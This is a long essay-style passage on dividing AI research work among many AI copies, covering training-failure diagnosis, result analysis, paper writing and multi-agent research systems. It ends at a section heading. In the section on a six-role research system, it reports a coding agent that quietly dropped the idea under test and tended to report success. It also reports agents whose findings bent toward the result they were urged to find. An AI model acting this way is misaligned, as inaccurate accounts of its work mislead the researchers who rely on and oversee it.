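When a large training run goes wrong, thousands of chips may sit idle or do useless work until somebody finds the cause. A laboratory would want to assign a hundred copies to the problem, but diagnosis is the strongest candidate for single-threaded work because the result of each test usually determines which test to run next.

Most interruptions to training runs no longer need a diagnosis. According to a talk by sam.onl (2026), the 16,000 chips that trained Meta's Llama 3 405B had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and automation handled 99 percent of them, leaving about four. The hard cases are faults that scripts can't identify, including some that make a model learn badly without stopping the run.

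### From symptom to cause

*916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, a report from the Marin project, which trains language models in public, describes a short diagnosis with all the usual steps. Late in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, somebody noticed that the error was rising when it should have been falling. The researchers reproduced the problem in a run that recorded more measurements, which showed values in the model's output layer growing out of control. They hypothesized that these values interacted badly with the low learning rate at the end of training, and tested this in a short run with a small penalty on large outputs. The error stopped rising, so they repeated the final phase with the penalty. If the error had kept rising, they would have had to revise the hypothesis and test again.

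These steps have to happen in order. Researchers have to notice a symptom before they can reproduce it, and a hypothesis about the output layer is hard to form or defend without measurements of that layer. The best test depends on which hypotheses are still plausible. If there are eight equally likely causes, tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes will find the right one in three rounds, while checking them individually takes 4.4 tests on average. With 1,024 possible causes, the first method takes 10 tests and the second takes about 512.

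Even the first step, deciding whether something is wrong, takes judgment. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes an OpenAI researcher's guess that about half of the things that look really bad during a run turn out to be fine. Software can watch many measurements at once, so copies could help here. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) describes monitors meant to catch warning signs before the error jumps, but notes that some of the most detailed measurements add too much overhead for routine use in the largest runs.

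### Two large runs from 2022

Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips between November 2021 and January 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the run's full logbook. The model's error repeatedly rose and did not recover. The researchers noticed that these rises coincided with very large outputs from the last layer and a collapse in the scaling factor that keeps tiny numbers from being rounded to zero.

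The OPT team usually restarted the run by lowering the learning rate and returning to a healthy checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in the run. They also tightened the limit on the size of each adjustment, reset the scaling factor, and installed newer training software. Switching to a simpler training method did not help. *OPT* (2022) describes several of these as "mid-flight" changes. The changes kept the run going but did not establish a single underlying cause.

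The OPT-175B training run needed at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the chips did useful training 52 to 59 percent of the time, so about 33 days of training took 56 to 63 days. Broken hardware caused part of the delay, so diagnosis took less than the full 23 to 30 or so days lost.

Meta could have tried the lower learning rate, the tighter limit and the new software in parallel, starting each from the same checkpoint. But even with a hundred copies of an AI researcher, it would have needed 992 chips for each branch, or to split 992 chips among the three and run each about a third as fast.

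While Google was training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, the loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, researchers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return at that point. They also trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint and saw no spike, so the spikes seemed to come from the combination of particular data and a particular model state, rather than from bad data alone. Skipping the batches and replaying them from another checkpoint each require only a checkpoint and the data, so Google could have run both tests in parallel. But skipping the batches took so little work that Google hardly needed a full explanation of the spikes.

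### Four faults in SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a smaller run in more detail. The company planned to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 chips, and had to solve four problems one after another.

| Symptom | Suspects, in order | Deciding evidence | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training slowed sharply within hours | Hardware, then storage | Slowdowns coincided with delays in reading data | Shared storage was full and kept removing data files |
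| Slowdowns continued after the data moved | Hardware, then the number of steps | They appeared on any single machine, and shrank in a run with fewer planned steps | The data loader built an index that grew with the number of steps |
| The error became noisier | The order of the data | The new loader read long documents from start to finish | One poor document could fill a whole batch |
| The model did worse than a smaller predecessor | The splitting of the model across chips | A small model learned worse with splitting than without | Chips holding different parts of the model used the same random seed |

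The fourth fault wasted the most training, because the team noticed it only after about 1 trillion tokens, around two days into the run, and had to start again. The error was still falling, so the team detected the fault only by comparing the run with saved checkpoints of the older model. It then found and fixed the fault within a day because it had already tested nearly everything else that differed between the two models. Laboratories can do much of that testing in parallel before a run starts, which leaves fewer steps to do one after another when the run fails.

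With hindsight, the team could have combined some of the diagnoses, at best reducing four rounds to two. The size of the dataset, the number of steps, and perhaps the condition of the hardware had changed since its successful trials. Testing the old and new version of each in every combination would have taken eight runs and might have exposed both causes of the slowdown in one round. The third fault appeared only when the team replaced the data loader to fix the second. The team could have tested for the fourth before launch, but it had also split the model across chips in earlier trials, and the results had seemed reasonable.

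Hugging Face suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that the seed fault also caused the instability often seen with two alternative training methods in earlier trials of 3-billion-parameter models. A hidden fault like this could mislead researchers even if they ran a thousand experiments in parallel.

### Six remedies for Marin's loss spikes

Marin later trained a 32-billion-parameter model with much the same recipe as its 8-billion-parameter model. The error spiked far more often than it had in the smaller model's run. At first it recovered quickly after each spike, and Marin reports that the model was performing much better than its test models had with the same amount of computing, so the team continued the run.

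The researchers noticed that unusually large adjustments came before the spikes. They tightened the limit on one measure of adjustment size at about step 56,400 and added a limit on another at about step 72,200. They also tried skipping suspicious steps. These changes may have made the spikes milder but didn't stop them. One of the limits was accidentally off for several thousand steps, which may have made the problem worse. The run was unusable by step 80,000.

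Next, the team rebuilt the training algorithm's record of recent adjustments from a good checkpoint, but the spikes returned after a few thousand steps. Switching to the Muon training method also failed. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) sums up the attempts to that point as "Nothing helped." The team then added QK-Norm, which rescales some of the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier words matter. The error recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared.

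The researchers had considered QK-Norm before the run but left it out because their 8-billion-parameter model and a trial of a 70-billion-parameter model had been stable without it, although other laboratories had reported that it prevented spikes. When trouble started, they tried it last. It may not have been the only solution, since Marin points out that Meta apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without it.

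All six remedies could have been tested from the checkpoint at step 56,400. If each needed 3,000 steps to show whether it worked, testing them all would have taken 18,000 steps, fewer than the 23,600 that passed before the team gave up on the original design. With six times as many chips, the team could have run the tests in parallel and finished them in the time of 3,000 steps. This is a good case for parallel diagnosis, though the team didn't have that many spare chips and the main run was still making progress.

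Marin also had to repeat the final phase of training, discarding about 1.07 trillion tokens of work, equal to a sixth of the finished model's training. The model had scored about 22 points lower on a test of school mathematics than the weakest comparison model. The cause was that its training data contained some of the test questions. Normally that would raise the score, but the training copies had a different format, and the model did badly on the standard one.

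Separately, the training error shifted near step 190,000 while the error on held-out text stayed the same. This suggested that the order of the training data was the cause, since a damaged model would probably have done worse on both. The two problems were unrelated, so different copies could have diagnosed them at the same time. The team fixed both in one new run.

### The suspect with the fewest votes

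OpenAI had to trace a much rarer fault while training GPT-4.5. Lockwood quotes staff describing a crash once every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to ignore. The run also had other symptoms that seemed unrelated. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, the team voted on the likely cause. The fewest votes went to the actual cause, the function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

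The function read the wrong part of memory, but only with certain data and in a rarely used part of the code. Timewell reports that the team had first suspected its own, more complicated code. Somebody eventually found the bug by reading the program, and one fix removed several symptoms. The notes don't record how much time the team lost.

Copies could have helped here by investigating every suspected cause at once. If a team checks ten suspected causes in order of votes, the one with the fewest votes has to wait nine rounds. Splitting the work by symptom would have been less useful, because each copy would have looked for a separate explanation when all the symptoms had the same cause.

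Confirming that a rare crash is fixed also takes time. If the program crashes once in 1,000 steps on average, a version that still has the fault has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 steps without crashing. The team therefore needs about 3,000 steps without a crash to be reasonably confident. Thirty jobs could run 100 steps each, but only if the crash also happens in jobs small enough to run side by side.

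### Testing 1,024 code changes

Parallel testing works best when a program used to work and one of a known list of changes broke it. Suppose the changes are in order and every version from the bad change onward has the fault. A researcher can find the bad change by bisection, testing the version halfway through the list, then the middle of whichever half contains the bad change, and so on. Testing several versions at the same time divides the list into more parts in each round.

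| Tests run together | Rounds | Total tests | Time if each test takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 hours |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 hours |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 6 hours |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 3 hours |

Running 31 tests at once gets the laboratory its answer five times as fast but uses about six times as much computing. It can also expose unreliable results. If each test has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, ten in a row are all correct only 60 percent of the time, and a single error can send the search into the wrong half. In a round of 31, the results should change from working to broken only once, so most errors are easy to spot.

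The computing needed to diagnose a fault depends on how much it takes to reproduce it. SmolLM3's seed fault took about 1 trillion tokens to become obvious in the main run. Running 31 tests of that length at once would require almost 12,000 chips, and all 62 tests would use more computing than five complete SmolLM3 runs. Hugging Face avoided this by using a smaller experiment that showed the same problem, which someone first had to devise.

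More tests don't help if the cause is missing from the list of candidates. The PyTorch fault was in outside software, so a search through OpenAI's own code changes could at most have found the change that first triggered it. Such a search would not identify a faulty chip either. If there is a 70 percent chance that the list contains the cause, no number of tests can raise the chance of finding it above 70 percent. Bisection can also fail if the fault occurs only when two changes are combined, and 1,024 changes form 523,776 possible pairs to consider.

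### When more readers help

Many copies of an AI agent can still look for causes that nobody has listed. Station, an AI agent system from Dualverse AI, found that the compiled code in the NanoGPT speedrun had been silently ignoring a setting called window_size. METR reports that people had missed this for months. The program still ran and its results improved, so they hadn't been forced to look for a bug.

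Reading code for faults parallelizes easily. If every reader had an independent 2 percent chance of noticing the ignored setting, 36 readers would find it about half the time, and 200 would find it 98 percent of the time. But copies of one model may overlook the same things, just as Carlini's 16 agents all got stuck on the same compiler bug. Copies also raise false alarms. If a thousand copies each report three possible faults, someone must sort through 3,000 reports, although many will be duplicates. Station's discovery is only one case, and people may have guided the search.

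A large collection of failures can reveal patterns that a single failure doesn't. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes how programs in a data service behind ChatGPT crashed after jumping to addresses that contained no code. Engineers at OpenAI studied a few crashes closely and ruled out hypotheses until none seemed possible. They had dismissed faulty hardware because the crashes happened in several regions and on several types of machine.

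They then had ChatGPT write a script to classify crash records, and ran it in parallel on every record from the past year. This revealed two unrelated faults. One group of crashes came from a single region and had a definite start date, which led the engineers to one bad machine. The other group was spread widely and was caused by an error in how the program recovered from exceptions. The engineers had earlier ruled out this error because of counterexamples that actually came from the bad machine.

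The case is good evidence that some diagnosis looks more single-threaded than it is because people have too little data. However, the service wasn't a training run, and a laboratory rarely has a year of comparable failures from one large model. The parallel part also took one script, and the engineers still had to reason through the second fault afterward. They traced it to an 18-year-old bug in a widely used library. The bug caused a crash only if a signal arrived between two particular instructions.

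### Ratings

| Measure | Known suspects and a cheap test | Unknown cause |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | Medium | High |
| Independence of attempts | High | Low |
| Ease of checking | High | Medium |
| Merge cost | Low | Medium |

When the possible causes are known, parallel tests can replace ten rounds with one or two, but noticing the symptom, reproducing it and confirming the fix still take time. The high serial depth for unknown causes is less certain, because in several of these cases researchers could have run more tests at once, though the useful combinations are much easier to see once the cause is known.

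Independence is high when each copy of a model is given a different possible cause to check. It is low when the copies have to come up with the causes themselves, because they probably favor the same explanations. Using different models might raise it to medium.

Checking a fix is easy if a short test reproduces the fault every time. Owen also considered the results of ordinary debugging fairly easy to verify. When the cause is unknown, ease of checking rates medium because the right fix may remove several symptoms at once, but a wrong one can seem to work for thousands of steps, as one of Marin's did.

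Merging test results is simple when the only question is which of several suspected causes is the real one. When the possible causes aren't known, someone has to find one explanation that fits all the evidence, or realize, as Bronson's team eventually did, that they need two.

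## Analyzing results and writing them up

When an experiment has finished and nobody suspects a bug, a researcher still has to interpret the results and explain them to others. Copies can share much of this work. Some can compute statistics while others read transcripts of a model's answers, draft the methods section, or check that each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Deciding which findings matter and what explanation fits them all is much harder to share.

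### Tasks that divide and conclusions that don't

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyzes a scientist's dataset in repeated cycles. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks at once, some analyzing data and others reading papers. It then adds the results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. A run of about 200 tasks takes up to 12 hours.

Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three of the system's reports. They confirmed 85.5 percent of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1 percent of those based on the literature, but only 57.9 percent of those that combined the two into an interpretation. The last figure matches 11 of 19 statements, so the true rate could be from about 36 to 77 percent. Still, the system seems to have been worse at combining findings than at producing them.

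Even reading transcripts takes some coordination. Suppose a model fails 2,000 test questions, and a copy needs a minute to classify each failure. A hundred copies finish in 20 minutes instead of 33 hours. But if one of them notices a failure that fits none of the categories, the others may have to reread their transcripts.

### Giving many analysts the same data

A laboratory can also have many copies analyze the same data separately. This measures how much the conclusion depends on the analyst, though it doesn't finish the analysis any sooner.

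In a well-known study, 29 teams of human analysts used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. As Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, similarly had at least five analysts reanalyze each of 100 published studies. Of the 504 new analyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original. If each analysis had an independent 74 percent chance of agreeing, five analysts would all agree on only 22 percent of claims, so some claims were probably much more robust than others. Five or ten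 analyses of the same claim can show how robust it is, which a single analysis can't. The analysts had seen the original studies, though, which may have made them agree more often.

AI agents make this kind of test easy to run, but their instructions can affect the answer. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four models, and an AI auditor accepted 67 percent of them as valid. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when agents were strongly encouraged to look for support than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. The instructions also affected the results among analyses that passed the audit. Only telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, although *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing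 conclusions. A laboratory testing its own training method should therefore not tell the agents which result it hopes for.

Copies also explore fewer options than people do. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a stock market fund. This took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while the human study it followed took 343 researchers a combined 27 years. All 150 agents independently chose the same basic statistical method, not the one that 58 percent of the human teams had used, though the wording of the task may have steered them. To measure market efficiency, every Claude Opus agent chose one measure, while 87 percent of the Claude Sonnet agents chose another. Adding a second model may therefore reveal more options than adding a hundred copies of the first.

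Gao and Xiao then tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of results, though a longer debate might do more. Showing agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced the spread, but mainly because the agents imitated those reports. To measure trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among copies that have read one another's conclusions is therefore weak evidence that the conclusions are right.

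Because most of the 150 agents repeated one another's choices, Gao and Xiao replaced them with a shorter process. One agent lists every reasonable way to analyze the data, another removes invalid options, and a script runs a selection of the valid combinations. The process takes eight agent sessions, and its median cost across ten published papers was $56 per paper. For two of the papers, none of the valid alternatives supported the published conclusion. The script's calculations can run in parallel, but a single capable agent can list the options.

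### Eight days on one problem

Researchers also analyze results to decide what to try next, and one long run may be better for this than many short ones. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs with 18 models on another version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR's version, which the expenditure horizons come from, measured training time. Prime Intellect's counts the training steps a small model needs to reach a fixed error, and most of the possible gains come from improving the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's parameters. The agents had eight chips and no internet access. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

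Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 81.7 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6 percent in 2.9 days and Kimi K3 closed 52.2 percent in 3.6 days, while several models closed less than 10 percent. About half of Fable 5's improvement came after the first day. At the end of the first day, it was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the typical 54-step difference between two runs of the same model.

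Nearly all the models reached the same ideas, none of them fundamentally new, so the stronger models stood out by handling their results more carefully. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single test or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful change because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three random starting points and kept small, inconclusive gains until they could check them.

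The stronger models also revisited old failures when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had given up on. Kimi K3 removed two changes from its previous record because a later change had made them useless. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

The instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the noise in the experiments, and agents in 62 of about 100 runs measured it themselves. These runs were concentrated among those with the best results. In 42 runs, agents also found that results vary slightly even with the same random starting point, but much less than between different ones. They could therefore compare two recipes more precisely by starting both from the same point. If that reduces the noise to a quarter, a comparison needs only a sixteenth as many repeats.

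A hundred new copies with no record of earlier tests would not know which failed ideas deserved a second try. The work need not stay in a single long run, though, because agents in these runs kept written notes and logs that other copies could read. A good note would record the whole recipe an idea failed with, since the idea may work with a different one. Once one copy has listed 40 rejected changes, others could test all 780 pairs of them at the same time.

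Prime Intellect didn't test whether a new copy with the notes would do as well as the original. An easy test would be to stop a run on the fourth day and let the original and several new copies continue separately. Sharing files may also have caused trouble, as it did in the Bun port. One agent suspected its helpers of changing its code and later told new ones not to edit anything.

The results are for the best runs rather than typical ones, because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and usually continued only the most promising after a day. The final runs varied widely in length, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared equal amounts of time, experiments or output. The company has an interest in one of the comparisons, which tested its own software for running agents, Prime Agent. Kimi K3 did 44 steps better with Prime Agent than with Kimi's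 own software, but a difference that size could easily be chance.

### Two unpublished research questions

Agents in the speedrun had a score for every experiment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents research questions from two unpublished conference papers, with no such score. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data that differs from what it was built for. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and separate credit for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

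The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a clearer rewrite.

The authors reviewed both papers and rejected them, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but the agents had tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and drawn conclusions that didn't follow. One agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, argued that no such method could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

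The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never seriously returned to any of them. Both finished with more than half their model credit unspent. The AI reviewers in the agents' own review process never accepted a draft. They pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

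A second attempt at the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team had not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5.

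The same model, Opus 4.8, made real progress in Prime Intellect's speedrun, closing 39.4 percent of the gap. There it could use a score to check whether each change had helped. This fits the idea that judging results was the main difficulty in the two papers, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

Two cases can't show whether more copies would have helped. As with the speedrun, a useful comparison would test three ways of spending the same budget, here $3,000. It could fund one long run, three $1,000 runs with an AI reviewer choosing the best paper, or three shorter runs followed by one copy that writes a single paper from all the results. $1,000 is nearly as much as the original agents spent. The human authors should grade all three papers from the $1,000 runs, without knowing how the agents produced them, in case the AI reviewer discards the best one. Detecting a rise in acceptances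 from 10 to 30 percent would take about 60 papers per group, or $540,000 in model credit for all three groups, although comparing scores instead of acceptances would take fewer papers.

### One writer or several

LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that originally had several agents write sections of a report in parallel. This was fast, but the sections did not fit together. LangChain kept the parallel research but had a single model call write the whole report afterward. *PaperOrchestra* (2026), a system for writing AI papers, makes its figures in parallel with another step, but one agent then drafts the methods, experiments and conclusion.

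Parallel writing can work with more planning and editing. In Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), agents agree on a detailed plan, then research and write their own sections at the same time. An editor reads the whole draft, finds repetition and contradictions, and decides which section should cover what. Other editors then revise the sections. The system scored 55.25 on a public benchmark, narrowly beating three commercial systems, the closest of which scored 54.95. But it also uses a different model, so the result doesn't show that several writers are as good as one. *ReasFlow* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for applied mathematics papers, with a coordinator that adds links between chapters.

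Parallel drafting probably saves AI systems little time unless each writer also does research. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, one copy can produce a 13,000-token paper in a little over two minutes, so eight copies would save less than two minutes. The methods section is the easiest part to assign separately because a copy can write it from the code. The copies writing the introduction and discussion first have to agree on what the results mean.

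Reading the papers takes people far longer. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of agents work on problems in optimization and physical science for several weeks. They estimate that fully reviewing the resulting notes, drafts and proofs would take them months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked so far. Copies could check each citation and recompute each number separately, but somebody still has to read the whole argument to judge whether the conclusion follows.

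### Ratings

| Measure | Analysis | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | Medium | High |
| Independence of attempts | Medium | Low |
| Ease of checking | Medium | Medium |
| Merge cost | Medium | High |

Analysis has medium serial depth because copies of a model can divide the calculations and reading among themselves, but the results often lead to questions that need another round. Kosmos can run about ten tasks at a time, which cuts the time to a tenth at best, not counting the time needed to interpret the results. Writing has high serial depth because models draft quickly, while planning, reading the whole draft and revising it have to happen in order. It would be lower for people, who spend much more of their time drafting.

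Copies make different choices when they analyze data, but their choices vary less than people's. The low independence rating for writing is less certain because it rests mainly on the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Those papers were on different subjects, but both were dense, full of caveats and over the page limit.

Checking is of medium difficulty for both analysis and writing because copies can verify numbers and citations one at a time, but interpretations take expert judgment. Separate statistics are easy to put in one table, but when conclusions conflict, someone has to find the choice that caused the conflict. Merging text is harder because a change to the main claim can affect every section.

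## Multi-agent research systems and where their division of labor stalls

A research project needs most of these activities, from ideas to writing, and a laboratory that assigns them to different copies of an AI has to pass work between the copies, which takes time and loses detail. Several groups have built systems that divide whole projects among AI agents, so we can see where these handovers cancel the gain from dividing the work.

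### Four ways to organize a team

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work at the same time without communicating, and a program collects their results at the end. In a centralized team, a coordinator agent hands out tasks and combines the answers. In a peer-to-peer team, agents message one another directly until they agree. A mixed team has a coordinator but also lets its workers message one another.

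A team's structure affects how much work its agents can do at once. If a coordinator runs four rounds with three workers, and each worker takes ten steps a round, the team does 120 steps of work in the time it takes to do 40, plus whatever time the coordinator needs between rounds. The next round also can't start until the slowest worker finishes. Independent agents never wait for each other, but they can't use what the others learn.

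### One question passed through a coordinator

Suppose a researcher notices that a small language model recites some web pages word for word, and asks a coordinator agent whether removing duplicate pages from the training data would help. The coordinator assigns one worker to read earlier papers, a second to run the experiment and a third to analyze the results.

The coordinator tells the second worker to find out whether removing duplicates lowers the model's error, but leaves out the reciting, which was the reason for the question. The worker finds that a filter for near-duplicates would take too long, uses one that removes only exact copies, and reports that the error fell slightly. The third worker receives a table of errors with no mention of the change of filter, and concludes that duplicates hardly matter. The coordinator then sends the researcher an answer about error instead of reciting.

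Agents can lose details as they pass work along, even when no single handover goes badly wrong. If each handover preserves a given detail 90 percent of the time, the detail survives four handovers only 66 percent of the time. The agents could send one another everything to avoid this, but then every agent has to read everything, and dividing the work saves much less.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) recorded a loss of this kind in a customer service experiment. A coordinator planned changes to a company's database, but only another agent could see the descriptions of the tools for making them. That agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders exactly as written.

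### Gains on finance, losses on crafting

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of team structures. It first covered 180 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, and later expanded to 260 across six benchmarks. Every structure used the same prompts and tools, with a matched total budget. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed on three of the six benchmarks.

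| Task | One agent | Independent | Coordinator | Peer to peer | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 | 60 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 | 35 |

The finance questions split easily because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. With a coordinator, the agents' success was 80.8 percent higher than a single agent's.

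The crafting tasks are short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A coordinated team had one agent look up the recipe, another craft the wall, and a third check an inventory they could all already see. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

Part of the loss comes from sharing a small budget. The agents had about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task on average, whatever the structure. A single agent took 7.2 turns, which leaves about 670 tokens for each, while a mixed team took 44.3 turns, which leaves about 110. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns with n agents:

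turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Extrapolating from much smaller teams gives about 157 turns for ten agents, or 31 tokens per turn, which is hardly enough to say anything. In a separate test with up to nine agents, an older Gemini model did best with seven and worse with more. But a laboratory that adds copies would normally give each one its own budget, so the part of the penalty that comes from sharing a budget may not apply.

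In the study, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and coordinated teams by a factor of 4.4. These factors estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work the errors caused. Measured by how many tasks failed, the factors are only about 1.1 to 1.3. A program joined the independent agents' answers without checking them, comparing them or taking a vote, so the result is not evidence against best-of-n.

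### The 45 percent line

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that extra agents help little, if at all, or do harm once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for teammates to fix, but the overhead of coordination remains. On the two benchmarks they added later, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best team would beat a single agent.

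This is less convincing than it looks. Each case used only 20 tasks, so a score could easily be off by 20 percentage points. A single agent that scores low by chance makes any team look better by comparison, which would produce some of the pattern even if teams added nothing. And the statistical model's estimate that extra agents help strong agents less is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

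Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers. With a limit on how much text it could write, a team of three agents averaged 28 points below a single agent. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicts a gain. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. They tested only one team design, mostly with fairly small models, and the team was at a disadvantage because its coordinator lacked tool descriptions.

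None of the six benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used tests open-ended machine learning research, although one includes some model-training tasks. The contrast between finance and crafting probably applies to such research too. Reading fifty papers for evidence on one question resembles the finance tasks, while tracing the cause of a failed training run resembles the crafting tasks, but with longer chains of dependent steps. The 45 percent threshold is harder to apply because an open-ended research question has no obvious success rate to compare with it.

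### Tournaments of hypotheses

Among systems built for research, teams of agents seem best suited to searching for hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system that suggests ideas to scientists, mostly in biology and medicine. A supervisor agent queues tasks for specialist agents, which write, criticize and compare hypotheses and improve the better ones. The comparisons form a tournament that rates each hypothesis by its wins and losses, as in chess. Agents can write and compare many hypotheses at once, but they have to wait for criticism of a hypothesis before they can improve it in response.

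The ratings, averaged across 203 research goals, kept rising throughout the runs with no sign of leveling off. But the system assigned these ratings itself. When experts ranked its proposals against those of three other AI models on 11 of the goals, it had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would give each an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

Laboratory tests are stronger evidence. Cancer specialists reviewed 30 of the system's top suggestions for using existing drugs against a form of leukemia and chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukemia cells. The system also suggested drugs that nobody had tried against this disease. The specialists picked three of these, and one worked in several cell lines. People had to choose and test the drugs, so more agents would only have made the list of suggestions longer.

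### A chain of six roles

Dividing a project by role gives each agent one stage, so very little runs in parallel. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a machine learning research system with separate agents for ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revision and outlining. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. The agents passed on their work as files in a shared folder.

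Three of its four projects failed. One was supposed to combine a model that predicts its surroundings with a method for searching ahead through possible actions. Training hit time limits after only 1 percent of its steps, so the coding agent rewrote the program with a simpler method that left out the search. The new program worked but no longer tested the original idea. In another instance, agents kept testing hypotheses against a baseline that performed 95 percent below published results, which made the comparison meaningless.

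The handovers helped hide such problems. The evaluating agent relied on the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs, and the coding agent tended to report success. The agent that outlined the paper did not read the earliest files, so the draft was a list of experiments with no explanation of why they were run. People, not agents, stopped most of the failed experiments.

The fourth project produced a paper on why one method of detecting jailbreak attempts fails. A conference for research with AI first authors accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewed it, and most considered it borderline. One success in four attempts, with models from 2025, is weak evidence of how often such a system would work.

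### When sharing less helps

Losing some context in a handover can help. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialist agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly on machine learning theory. It can work on proofs and experiments at the same time. When the proof and experiment sides shared everything, they settled on the same view of the problem and missed the same things. The papers improved when the two sides agreed on the main claims at the start and then exchanged information only at set points.

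Planning also improved when three agents debated the plan instead of one agent writing it alone. A single agent tended to settle too early on a generic plan. The three agents argue for practical relevance, mathematical rigor and a clear story, and must resolve their disagreements explicitly. In later stages, three different models can optionally work separately and criticize one another's drafts, which raises the typical cost of a run from $10–40 to $50–200.

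Debugging the parallel parts still takes a lot of work. A malformed file or an outdated result may cause no trouble until hours later, when it disrupts another agent's work and somebody has to trace the problem back to its source. The system saves its intermediate files and messages so that people can inspect a failed run and resume it, which makes the source easier to find.

All of this comes from the developers' own experience, which they haven't yet backed with a benchmark. The system's internal reviewer scores drafts only to decide whether to send them back for revision. Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave judgments of novelty and correctness to people.

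### Peers against coordinators

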